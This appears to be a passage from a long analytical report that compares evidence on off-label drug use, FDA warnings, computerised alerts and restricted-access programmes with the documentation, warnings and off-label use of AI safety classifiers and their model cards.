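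Most prescription records omit the reason for the drug, but these clinics used an electronic prescribing system that required the doctor to enter at least one reason for every prescription. *Assessing the accuracy of using diagnostic codes from administrative data* (Wong, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2018) describes the system. Doctors chose a reason from a menu or typed one in. The menu listed approved and unapproved uses together without marking which was which, so it did not prompt doctors to pick an approved reason for the sake of appearances. When researchers compared the entries with a separate review of patients' charts, they found that the entries included 98.5% of the reasons in the charts and that 97.0% of the entries were correct.

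Doctors also recorded why they stopped a drug. According to MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events*, each of the study's 3,484 adverse events led a doctor to stop the drug, so side effects that patients tolerated would not have been counted. The adverse events included hallucinations in patients taking trazodone, an antidepressant, for insomnia, and weight gain in patients taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for depression.

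The table gives the event rates. A person-month is one patient taking one drug for one month. The third column shows the rates as events per 1,000 patients who each take a drug for a year. The last column gives the adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rate with that of on-label use after adjusting for other differences the researchers could measure, such as sex and the number of drugs taken.

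| Use | Events per 10,000 person-months | Events per 1,000 patients in a year | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 15 | 1 |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 24 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label, strong evidence | 13.2 | 16 | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |
| Off-label, no strong evidence | 21.7 | 26 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |

The study compares each off-label subgroup with on-label use, not with the other subgroup. MDedge wrongly describes the 54% increase as the gap between unsupported and supported off-label use. The abstract gives no ratio for that comparison, but dividing 1.54 by 1.10 gives about 1.4. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.8, so the difference between supported and unsupported use is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

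Eguale and colleagues are a little too firm in concluding that off-label use with strong evidence had the same risk as on-label use. Only about 3,400 prescriptions were off-label with strong evidence, and the confidence interval includes a risk up to 38% higher. It does exclude an increase as large as the 54% estimated for unsupported use.

### Whether sicker patients explain the gap

The Quebec patients were not randomly assigned to on-label or off-label treatment. Steven Feldman, a doctor at Wake Forest University who has studied off-label use of skin drugs, told Boggs that patients with a straightforward approved treatment would often have received it. Those who got something else had often already tried the approved drugs or had none available, and such patients could do worse on any drug.

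The adjustment reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The event rate for off-label use was 58% higher than for on-label use before adjustment and 44% higher after. The number of drugs a patient took mattered far more than whether the use was off-label. Compared with patients on one or two drugs, those on five to seven had about three times the risk and those on eight or more had over five times the risk, according to McGill University. Prescription records show how many drugs a patient takes, but they can't fully capture how severe an illness is or how many treatments have already failed.

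Some evidence counts against the simplest version of Feldman's objection. Blankart and Lichtenberg quote Eguale and colleagues as finding that sicker patients were less likely to receive off-label drugs, perhaps because their doctors had less room to experiment. That would make off-label use look safer than it is. But the finding doesn't settle the matter, because a patient with few other illnesses can still have one complaint that no standard drug relieves.

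The way the study measured harm could also widen the gap. It counted an adverse event only when the drug was stopped, and a doctor who is uneasy about an unproven use may stop the drug at the first sign of a problem. The same unease could help explain why supported off-label uses appeared safer than unsupported ones. The doctors were also volunteers. Wong and colleagues report that about a quarter of eligible doctors joined the programme, and that they tended to be younger and see fewer patients than those who didn't.

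Feldman also thinks the extra risk is too small to act on and that the data support leaving doctors alone. Off-label use was associated with about nine more stopped drugs per 1,000 patients a year. That increase is modest for a single patient with no better option, but it is harder to dismiss across a health system with millions of off-label prescriptions, most of them without strong evidence.

### Later studies

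Research from the past three years gives the Quebec result mixed support. In line with that result, Blankart and Lichtenberg found that patients whose prescriptions were all on-label were 3.4 percentage points less likely to report a limitation in their activities than patients whose prescriptions were all off-label, after allowing for 477 medical conditions. But they describe the result as a correlation. The survey they used didn't record how severe each condition was, and doctors may prescribe more off-label drugs to people whose health is already poor.

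*Adverse drug reactions in paediatric surgery* (Pérez-Ingidua, Rivas-Paterna et al., 2024) followed 311 children through operations at a Madrid hospital. With each additional off-label drug, a child's odds of an adverse reaction roughly tripled, even after adjusting for the total number of drugs. Only 4 of the 103 reactions were serious. Low blood pressure and nausea were among the most common, and 84.5% of the reactions were predictable from how the drugs work. Approval for use in children would not have changed how an anaesthetic lowers blood pressure, so children given more off-label drugs may have had more reactions partly because they received stronger combinations.

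*Serious Adverse Drug Reactions Associated with Off-Label and Unlicensed Drug Use* (Joksimovic, Spasic and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest challenge to the Quebec result. It examined 14 years of Serbian reports on children and found that 12.1% of reactions to off-label drugs were serious, compared with 9.2% for on-label drugs. After adjustment for age, the number of suspected drugs and the type of drug, off-label status was no longer independently linked to seriousness. Newborns explain much of the original difference, since almost 40% of the drugs suspected in their cases were off-label and their reactions were serious far more often.

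The Serbian data include only children with a reported reaction, so they can show whether reactions to off-label drugs are more severe, but not whether they are more frequent, which the Quebec study measured. None of these three studies separates off-label uses with good evidence from those without it, so none of them tests the most useful part of the Quebec result.

### What off-label use is good for

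Many patients have no approved drug for their condition, so any drug they take for it is off-label. Frost, Okun and colleagues (2011), in *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, cite a study which found that 89% of the psychiatric disorders in the standard American manual had no approved medication. People with rare diseases also have few approved options, because companies have little reason to run trials for them. Labels can also fail to reflect what is known about how drugs work. Vijay and colleagues note that escitalopram has US approval for generalised anxiety disorder. Citalopram, a mixture of the same molecule and its mirror image, does not have that approval.

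Off-label use can also reveal new treatments. Frost and colleagues analysed records from PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients enter the drugs they take and why. Among 220 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles) who took amitriptyline, 88 took it to treat excess saliva. Dry mouth, a well-known side effect of the drug, was the effect these patients wanted. Across the site, 52% of those who rated amitriptyline for an off-label purpose found it moderately or very effective, compared with 40% of those who rated it for depression, its approved use. Only 70 people rated it for depression, and patients' own ratings can't distinguish a drug's effect from a placebo effect, but researchers can use them to decide what to test.

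Amitriptyline has since had such a test for another off-label use, insomnia. *Effectiveness of low-dose amitriptyline and mirtazapine in patients with insomnia disorder*, a randomised trial in Dutch general practices, compared the two antidepressants with a placebo in 80 patients. Doctors already prescribed both drugs widely for insomnia, without placebo-controlled evidence. After six weeks, scores on a 28-point insomnia scale were 6.0 points lower with mirtazapine than with the placebo and 3.4 points lower with amitriptyline. The trial was small, but it improved the evidence for prescribing these drugs for insomnia without any change to their labels.

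Trials like this are less common than they should be. Frost and colleagues put the cost of a late-stage trial at more than $26,000 per patient, and a manufacturer whose drug already sells well for an unapproved use has little incentive to pay for one that might fail. Doctors then rely on weak studies. For example, modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, has been studied as a treatment for fatigue in multiple sclerosis. The most cited paper on this use had been cited nearly 250 times, yet it had only 65 patients at its nine-week end point.

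A legal requirement for evidence may reduce unsupported off-label prescribing. China's Physician Law of 2021 allows off-label use only when no better treatment exists, evidence-based medicine supports the use, the patient consents and the hospital approves. Liang and Cai cite a maternity hospital where the share of inpatient off-label prescriptions without sufficient evidence fell from 30% in the first half of 2021 to 9% in the first half of 2022. It is hard to know how much of the fall the law caused, because the data cover one hospital and have no comparison group.

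### What doctors say they do with unfavourable data

Chansky and colleagues, two of whom worked for the FDA, interviewed 35 cancer specialists and 35 primary care doctors in the United States. Of the 70 doctors, 63 prescribed off-label, and about two-thirds of those had never seen data against an off-label use. Some doctors had seen such data and prescribed the drug anyway, most often because the patient had no other options.

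The interviewers then showed every doctor a short report in favour of using imiquimod, a skin cream, for an early form of melanoma, an unapproved use. Each doctor read three alternative notices for the report, in random order. The most detailed notice summarised a study in which the cancer returned in 9.6% of patients within three years and a tenth of patients withdrew because of adverse reactions. Another cited the same study without giving its results. The vaguest said only that other studies might not support the report's conclusion.

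After reading the detailed notice, more than three-quarters of the doctors said they would not prescribe the drug for this use or would be less likely to, compared with slightly fewer than half after reading the vague one. One doctor said the vague notice "makes me sleep best at night", since it gave no results to worry about. Of the 70 doctors, 57 preferred the detailed notice.

These are stated intentions from doctors who had just discussed off-label prescribing in an interview and who didn't normally treat this disease. Real prescribing might change much less. The comparison between the three notices is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the same doctors read all of them. It also suggests that OpenAI's advice against using gpt-oss-safeguard for chat would have more effect if the download page gave the measured results on suicidal intent.

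### Evidence and purpose in classifiers

If the Quebec pattern holds for software, a buyer should ask for test results on the particular use before asking whether the label covers it. The classifier experiments fit the pattern, but there are too few of them to prove it. HarmBench's classifier did badly on contested answers within its intended use. NVIDIA's detector for poisoned data is an off-label use of the original classifier, but it has its own tests.

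Evidence is also much easier to get for classifiers. LatchBio needed only 73 tasks for its biology test, and no patients had to consent or take a risk. Feldman's objection is easier to address too. If a team runs a guard on Yoruba posts because no available guard lists the language, poor results could reflect a hard task rather than a bad choice of guard. Researchers can check by running several guards on the same posts, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient for the first time with two different drugs.

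The harder problem is knowing what people use classifiers for. Even in medicine, it is difficult to infer from records why a drug was prescribed. Wong and colleagues took 77,700 antidepressant prescriptions for which Quebec doctors had recorded a reason, and tried to infer that reason from diagnosis codes in billing and hospital records. The codes identified 31.2% of the prescriptions for anxiety and stress, the best result of the 13 conditions, and only 4.9% of those for sleeping disorders. A researcher with only the codes would have concluded that doctors hardly ever prescribed antidepressants for sleep, although a tenth of the prescriptions were for sleeping disorders.

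The maker of an open classifier has even less information about how it is used than billing codes provide about prescriptions. Asking users for their purpose at download would provide some information, but a user can run the same copy as a chat filter one month and use it as a training reward the next. The Quebec system avoided the equivalent problem by collecting a reason with every prescription.

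## Whether warnings change behaviour: studies of drug labels and model documentation

The doctors Chansky and colleagues interviewed said that detailed unfavourable results would make them prescribe less. Prescription records can show whether doctors do so after a real warning. The FDA can write to doctors, publish a safety alert or require a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. Researchers have measured the effects of dozens of these warnings. There is much less research on model cards, and most of it concerns what developers write, not what users do.

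### Twenty years of FDA warnings

In 2012, Stacie Dusetzina of Harvard Medical School and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings, a third of which concerned antidepressants. The effects were "varied and unpredictable", according to UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), a summary from the university where the study's director worked. After the FDA warned that rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, raised the risk of heart problems, patients switched to other diabetes drugs. In 2010, the FDA warned asthma patients not to take long-acting beta agonists, a class of inhaled drugs, without a second drug to control the disease. Use of the second drug was low before the warning and did not rise significantly afterwards.

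Requests for extra monitoring had the least effect. For example, the FDA recommended checking patients on antipsychotics for diabetes, but doctors did not order more glucose tests. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US government summary of the review, describes the gains in monitoring as minimal or temporary. Warnings against combining drugs worked better, but slowly. The FDA first warned against prescribing cisapride, a heartburn drug, with certain other medicines in February 1995, and doctors changed their prescribing substantially only after a third alert in June 1998.

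Warnings aimed at one group of patients often affected others. When the FDA issued advisories about antidepressants for children and adolescents, use also fell among adults. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011), a presentation of the review's results, adds that patients and doctors were largely unaware of the specific recommendations. That may help explain the spillover, since a doctor who remembers only that a drug is under suspicion might avoid prescribing it to anyone. Changes in use were more likely among new users than among patients already taking a drug, and use fell faster when there were alternatives.

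If users of safety classifiers behave similarly, asking them in the model card to test a guard on their own data may achieve less than naming a better guard for the job. A warning added after release would mainly reach people who haven't chosen a guard yet, because those who already have a copy don't need to look at the card again.

### Separating a warning from a trend

Prescribing may already be falling when a regulator issues a warning, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then count that decline as an effect of the warning. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about the bladder drug mirabegron, notes that studies that ignore existing trends may overestimate the effect of warnings, and that more rigorous studies tend to report smaller or mixed effects.

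An interrupted time series uses repeated measurements from before the warning to project what would have happened without it. A common model is

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·P(t) + d·P(t)·(t − T).

Here Y(t) is the rate of use in month t, T is the month of the warning, and P(t) is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards. The starting level is a, and the monthly trend before the warning is b. The apparent effect of the warning is a sudden change in level, c, and a change in the monthly trend, d.

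Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 patients take a drug and that the number falls by one a month. After a year it has reached 88, and the regulator issues a warning. A year later it is 70. Use has fallen by 18 since the warning, but the earlier trend alone would have brought it down to 76, so the time-series estimate of the warning's effect is a fall of 6.

Even that fall of 6 could have another cause, such as a new treatment guideline issued in the same month. A comparison group helps to rule this out. Suppose doctors use a second drug for the same illness, and the regulator has issued no warning about it. If use of that drug also ends the year at 6 below its projection, subtracting one fall from the other gives an estimated effect of zero for the warning. This estimate is valid only if the guideline affected both drugs equally and the warning didn't change use of the second drug.

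### Montelukast and the fluoroquinolones

Two studies from May 2026 reached opposite conclusions about boxed warnings. One reason to give them different weight is that their comparison groups were not equally close matches.

*Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance records from October 2017 to the end of 2022 to study a drug for asthma and allergies. The records covered about 590,000 to 750,000 asthma patients in the months the paper describes. In March 2020, the FDA announced a boxed warning about the drug's possible psychiatric side effects, including suicidal thoughts. Before the warning, 5.8 of every 1,000 patients not already taking montelukast started it each month. After the warning, the rate fell by 1.7 per 1,000, or about 30%, and stayed at the lower level.

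Total use, which consists mostly of patients already on the drug, began to decline slowly rather than dropping suddenly. The published decrease of about 5% compares the start of the study, when use was 160 per 1,000 patients, with its end in December 2022, when use was about 152. Use may have been rising slightly before the warning, though the trend was not statistically significant. If that trend had continued, use would have reached about 172 per 1,000 by December 2022, and the actual figure was about 12% lower.

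Patients already taking montelukast had less reason to change treatment. Those without psychiatric symptoms may have felt that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and many were taking it because other treatments had failed. Some patients and doctors may not have known about the warning.

The pandemic began in the same month as the warning and may explain some of the drop in new use, since people who couldn't see a doctor were unlikely to start a new asthma drug. But the lower rate lasted well beyond the first lockdowns, which counts against a purely temporary disruption. Shanmugam and colleagues found that the monthly trend in total use fell by 0.9 per 1,000 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.2) relative to other asthma drugs that patients don't inhale. They don't report this comparison for new use, where the 30% drop occurred. Most of the comparison patients were on newer injected drugs whose use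 was already growing, so they are not a close match.

*Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings* (Jia, Flory and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between two classes of antibiotics, using records from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. Fluoroquinolones can damage tendons, nerves and the aorta. The FDA issued boxed warnings about them in 2013, 2016 and 2018, and the 2016 warning restricted their use for sinusitis, bronchitis and uncomplicated urinary infections. Macrolides, the comparison group, have some of the same uses and received no new warning.

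The average rate of fluoroquinolone prescribing fell from 1,279 per 1,000 patients in 2013 to 1,222 in 2023. Those two figures alone don't show that the warnings caused the decline. An earlier study found a decline after the 2013 and 2016 warnings but did not account for wider changes in antibiotic use. The table shows the average yearly change in each class. The figures for the later period are calculated from the published rates for 2015 and 2023.

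| Class | 2013 to 2015 | 2015 to 2023 | Change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoroquinolones | −11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 |
| Macrolides | −6.6 | −1.1 | +5.5 |

Prescribing of both classes fell more slowly after the 2016 warning than before it. Subtracting 5.5 from 7.5 gives +2.0, close to the +2.08 that Jia and colleagues estimated with a full model (95% interval −4.91 to 9.08). If the warning had worked, this number would have been clearly negative. Jia and colleagues attribute the general decline largely to the rapid expansion after 2014 of stewardship programmes, in which hospitals and clinics work to reduce needless antibiotic use.

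This result has weaknesses too. Only three yearly measurements predate the 2016 warning, and the first warning, in 2013, may already have affected the earlier trend. The records don't give the reason for a prescription, so a fall in the three restricted uses could have gone unnoticed. *Depleted before the dose*, a 2026 paper on the drugs' side effects, cites evidence that prescribing for those three uses didn't fall significantly either.

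The rates also imply more than one fluoroquinolone prescription per patient per year, which is implausibly high for all of a doctor's older patients. If the researchers divided by the number of patients who received the drug, their measure would miss anyone whose doctor read the warning and never prescribed the drug. With montelukast, the warning seemed to matter most among new users. Jia and colleagues therefore make a good case that the warnings did not cause the whole decline, but a weaker case that they had no effect.

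*Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) gives a better estimate of the average effect. It covers 24 warnings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Denmark, and usually compares drug use with that in a country that had issued no such warning. It excludes warnings that came within six months of another measure affecting the same drug. For the 20 warnings that didn't concern doses, use fell by an average of 5.8% (95% interval 0.7% to 10.9%) over the following 11 months. The effects varied between drugs, but a typical warning probably changes prescribing by much less than a third.

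### Telling doctors what to do

In Scotland, two warnings about prescribing antipsychotics to people with dementia had different effects. Doctors often prescribe antipsychotics to calm agitated patients with dementia, although the drugs raise the risk of stroke and death. Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, followed patients with dementia at 87 general practices from 2001 to 2011.

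In March 2004, the British regulator sent all prescribers a letter marked "Urgent message". The regulator told them not to use two antipsychotics, risperidone and olanzapine, for the behavioural symptoms of dementia, and to review patients already taking drugs of this type. The share of patients on any antipsychotic had been rising by 0.6 percentage points a quarter. It immediately dropped by 5.9 points, from a modelled level of about 21%, and then stayed roughly flat. More patients than usual stopped taking the drugs just after the letter.

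The second warning, in March 2009, extended the first to all antipsychotics. It appeared in a bulletin with limited circulation and asked doctors to weigh the risks carefully, but did not tell them to review current patients. Prescribing did not drop immediately but declined gradually, from 18.4% of patients in early 2009 to 13.5% two years later, mainly because fewer patients started the drugs.

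The letter's specific instructions are a plausible reason for the faster response, especially since one of them concerned existing patients, whom warnings often fail to reach. But the letter was also marked urgent and sent to everyone, and the study can't separate the effects of these features from the effect of the wording. The study also had no comparison group, and other guidance on the same subject came out around the time of the 2009 bulletin. The decline after the bulletin was slower but still reached almost five percentage points within two years, so the two declines differed more in speed than in eventual size.

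Larger studies disagree about whether warnings work better when they give specific advice. *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK*, by Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, pooled studies of British warnings. Morrow and colleagues cite its finding that prescribing changed by 34% in the intended direction when a warning changed or restricted the approved use, against 11% when it only alerted doctors to a risk. In their own study of 20 warnings, Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference between those with explicit prescribing advice and those without. They chose that comparison after seeing the main results, and 20 warnings are too few to rule out a moderate difference. They also note that earlier reviews covered few types of drug and that researchers may be more likely to publish large effects.

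A classifier's maker could write specific advice, such as "do not use this model as a chatbot; use gpt-oss-120b instead", with almost no effort, so weak evidence is enough to justify recommending it. Delivering the advice the way the 2004 letter was delivered would be harder, because the maker of an open model usually has no list of the model's users.

### When a warning does harm

Warnings can also deter people from using something that would have helped them. In November 2007, the FDA warned of reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour in people taking varenicline, a drug that helps smokers quit. It issued a public health advisory in February 2008 and added a boxed warning in July 2009. A large trial published in 2016 found no significant increase in psychiatric effects compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

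*Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) found that in the health system for US veterans, the number of patients taking varenicline each quarter fell by 68.7% in the year after the February 2008 advisory, from 32,581 to 10,182. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell by 38.0%. The boxed warning came after most of the decline, and use among veterans then fell by a further 18.5%.

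The FDA's warnings were not the only cause of the larger fall. Newspaper reports and a hostile congressional hearing had accused the veterans' health system of giving a dangerous drug to traumatised patients. The health system then issued its own warnings and required doctors to assess a patient's suicide risk before prescribing. The Medicaid figure is probably closer to the effect of the FDA's warnings alone, though it has no comparison group.

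Desai and colleagues estimated the cost in lives. If use among veterans had stayed at its 2008 rate through 2016, 411,712 more patients would have taken varenicline. They assumed that about 5 in every 100 of them would have quit for good with varenicline but not with nicotine replacement:

411,712 × 0.0499 ≈ 20,544 extra quitters.

Using death rates from a separate study of people who quit smoking, they calculated that the lost opportunities could have led to 454 deaths. They acknowledge that the figure is uncertain. No study had directly compared long-term deaths between the two treatments, and a two-year British study found no difference. Their records also count a patient again in each quarter of treatment, so the number of people who missed out may be smaller than 411,712. But varenicline use was growing quickly before the warnings, and the estimate assumes no further growth.

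The 2012 review includes a similar case, in which one study suggested that suicides increased after the advisories on antidepressants for young people because depression went untreated. Researchers may be overlooking other examples, since Goedecke (2018), a review of 153 studies of regulatory action on medicines, reports that they rarely evaluated unintended consequences such as switching to another treatment.

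A warning on a guard model could backfire in the same way. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed most of the unsafe steps on AgentDojo, and a developer who read that on its card might run an agent with no guard at all. Many patients did at least switch from varenicline to nicotine replacement, though it was an inferior substitute. A card that reports a failure should therefore also state whether the guard is still better than no guard and which alternative did better on the same test, which for AgentDojo would be TS-Guard.

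### Alerts at the moment of prescribing

A doctor may have read a drug's boxed warning months before seeing a patient it applies to, but prescribing software can show an alert as the doctor orders the drug. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of such alerts, 58 of which reported better prescribing.

Alerts improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials (62%), but in 50 of 56 before-and-after and time series studies (89%). Randomised trials assign doctors or patients to alerts by chance, so other changes should affect the groups with and without alerts about equally. Of the other 56 studies, 40 didn't account for seasonal changes, which affect prescribing of drugs such as antibiotics. Hospitals may also introduce alerts alongside training or new rules, and in a simple comparison, any improvement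 from those would appear to come from the alert.

These percentages are shares of studies and don't measure the size of the effects. A small trial can miss a real improvement, which could account for part of the gap. The trials also had faults, since only 2 of the 13 clearly concealed in advance who would get the alert. Still, most of the trials found a benefit, which makes alerts one of the better supported ways to change prescribing, though less reliable than a reader would conclude from the headline figure.

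The benefit to patients is less certain, because 58 of the 69 studies didn't measure it. Alerts can also cause harm. In one trial, an alert made it very hard to order warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Four patients who needed immediate treatment got it late, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Doctors also learn to ignore alerts. Bell and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which are clinically irrelevant. Where doctors overlook warnings altogether, the FDA can require a further step. For example, it once required patient consent for certain anaemia drugs in cancer care, the subject of *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*.

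Software around a guard model could give similar alerts for some off-label uses. A program that runs WildGuard could detect Spanish text and print a notice that the model card lists only English. It could also warn users when an input is much longer than any in the guard's tests. It couldn't detect whether a score was going to a moderator or into a training reward. Users could delete the alert from open code, but they would have seen it first. Developers would probably learn to ignore the alert, as doctors do with drug alerts, if it appeared whenever a harmless message contained a foreign word.

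### What model cards leave out

Warnings can only change users' behaviour if developers write them. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022, more than a year before Meta released Llama Guard. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how often the cards included certain sections.

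| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |

Popular models had better cards, but most of those cards still had no section on limitations. The figures are approximate because a program identified the sections by keywords. Only 8% of the sections on uses discussed misuse or uses outside the model's scope. The cards for WildGuard and Minos, two newer safety classifiers, have the same gap.

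Developers may omit a model's limits partly because limits are hard to write about. Liang and colleagues cite a Hugging Face survey in which respondents found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. Yet Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, which reports the survey, indicates that the section on bias, risks and limitations was among the first readers would look at. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared documentation with 43 ethical requirements and found that developers concentrate on a model's capabilities and reliability and neglect matters such as fairness and user autonomy.

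Model cards may improve if data scientists are prompted to complete them as they work. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022) describes a tool that does this. In a study with 16 participants, those who had the tool paid more attention to ethical concerns and to the context in which the model was developed. The study did not measure how the cards affected readers.

### Whether anyone heeds them

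Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Those 92 models served as a control group, as macrolides did for fluoroquinolones.

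Liang and colleagues added the model cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell within the three weeks after each batch, and it should have affected the comparison models as well. The second batch was so small that a burst of interest in one or two models could explain the 29% rise.

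Even a reliable increase in downloads wouldn't show that people heeded the cards. A good card can promote the model, and one that warned unsuitable users away might reduce downloads. The researchers didn't measure what anyone did with the models.

A broader review, *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), found limited evidence that documentation directly improves how organisations govern AI. It examined 37 proposals for documenting AI systems, only eight of which came with empirical evidence about their use, and 14 further empirical studies. It also reports that many practitioners look at documentation only briefly before asking colleagues for an explanation. Someone who downloads a guard from another company usually can't ask its developers and has only the model card.

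The closest thing to a controlled test of how documentation affects readers looked at datasheets, which describe training data instead of models. Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), investigated whether engineers notice ethical problems in training data and act on them. As Winecoff and Bogen summarise this line of work, participants with documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, though those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan.

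Documentation may therefore help people notice a problem without helping them solve it. A moderator who reads that a guard does badly in Yoruba still needs to know what to do about it. The model card could advise users to keep the policy in English.

Other studies rely on what practitioners say. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* is based on interviews with 14 people at one large technology company. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 people simple labels for AI models, modelled on the energy labels for household appliances. Most of the reactions they highlight were favourable, and participants found the labels easier to understand than model cards and research papers. But the labels covered speed, accuracy and energy use, not safety, and five participants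 had previously worked with at least one of the researchers. Participants also didn't have to choose a model that they would then use.

None of these studies tests whether a warning about a particular use stops people from using a model that way. The evidence is far weaker than for drugs, where the better studies at least measure prescriptions against a comparison group. Hugging Face could run a stronger test by randomly showing visitors one of two versions of a safety classifier's model card. One version would have only the usual description, and the other would also report a measured failure in a particular use and name a better model for it. The site could compare how many visitors in each group downloaded the better model.

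Research papers would show how guards are actually used. If AI2 added a warning against using WildGuard to judge Chinese answers, researchers could count the papers that used it this way each month before and after the change. Papers using another English-only guard whose model card had not changed could serve as the comparison group.

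## Restricted access: drug programmes, model licences and gated downloads

A doctor can read a boxed warning and prescribe the drug anyway. For some drugs with serious risks, the FDA therefore requires a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme that can require a doctor to complete training, a patient to sign a form or a laboratory to return a test result before the patient gets the drug. Model makers can restrict access too, by forbidding some uses in the licence, asking users for details before a download, or running the model on their own servers without releasing the weights.

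### How a REMS controls supply

Some REMS programmes only send information to doctors and patients, but most also set conditions on access. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS in May 2023, that 59 of them had such conditions, and that the evidence on whether the conditions work is mixed.

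A programme for a drug that causes birth defects could combine several conditions from FDA's *What's in a REMS?*. The doctor takes training and enrols. Doctor and patient sign an agreement about the risk, and a patient who could be pregnant takes a pregnancy test. Before dispensing the drug, a certified pharmacy checks that the doctor is certified, the patient is enrolled and the test is negative. If the programme requires a monthly test, the pharmacy can repeat the check each time the patient needs more of the drug. The maker of a downloadable model can check a user only once, before the download, because the user can keep using the same copy.

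### Anaemia drugs in cancer and dialysis

Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents treat anaemia by making the body produce more red blood cells. Dialysis patients and some cancer patients whose chemotherapy has lowered their blood counts take them. Trials linked the drugs to blood clots, tumour growth and earlier death, and in March 2007 the FDA issued boxed warnings. In 2010 it added a REMS for cancer patients only. Doctors and hospitals had to be certified, and the doctor and patient had to sign a form before each new course of treatment. Dialysis patients didn't need a form, so comparing the two groups looks like a natural test of documented consent.

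Use of erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs) collapsed among cancer patients. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* followed chemotherapy patients in the US veterans' health system from 2005. The share receiving epoetin fell from 22% to 1%, and the share receiving darbepoetin, a longer-acting ESA, fell from 11% to 1%. Prescribing changed much less among dialysis patients. *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients* (Thamer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) compared the 30 months before the 2007 warning with the 30 months after it. The average weekly dose was 7% lower after the warning, but the time series showed no significant drop when the warning was issued.

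Consent can't explain this contrast, because most of the decline in cancer care came before the REMS began in 2010. Use among veterans was falling even before the boxed warning and was negligible by 2010. The dialysis study ends in August 2009, so it tests only the warning. The FDA also examined outpatient cancer practices from 2006 to 2014. According to its *Information on Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESA)*, the REMS had "minimal impact" beyond the changes that followed earlier measures, and the agency dropped it in 2017.

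Payment is a better explanation. In 2007, Medicare limited its coverage for cancer patients to those with low blood counts. It continued to pay for the drugs in dialysis patients with higher counts, and the drugs brought in about 22% of dialysis centres' income. Non-profit centres cut the average weekly dose by about 2,500 units right after the warning, while for-profit centres, which provided about 80% of the treatment, made no significant change. Profit doesn't explain everything, since the largest non-profit chain raised its doses, although from a low starting point. The veterans' doctors earned a fixed salary whatever they prescribed.

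The REMS may have led doctors to start treating veterans later. After it began, doctors started treatment when red cells made up an average of 21% of a patient's blood, compared with 30% before. The researchers suggest that the consent process made patients and doctors reluctant to start treatment earlier. But by then only about 1% of patients received each drug, and those patients may have been unusually ill. Blood clots and deaths did not fall measurably after either the warning or the REMS.

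### Japan's registration rules

In December 2019, Japan introduced a national registration system for extended-release methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Doctors, pharmacies and patients all have to register. Kotake, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Association between dispensing regulations for extended-release methylphenidate and prescription trends in Japan*, found that prescriptions immediately dropped by 7% and that their yearly growth then slowed from 27% to 9%. At the earlier rate, prescriptions would double in about three years, compared with a rise of about 30% over the same period at the later rate.

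That is a large change, but the study has only six yearly figures, three before the rules and three after, and no comparison drug. The later years overlapped with the pandemic. Japan also approved another ADHD drug, lisdexamfetamine, in 2019, and some patients may have started it instead of methylphenidate.

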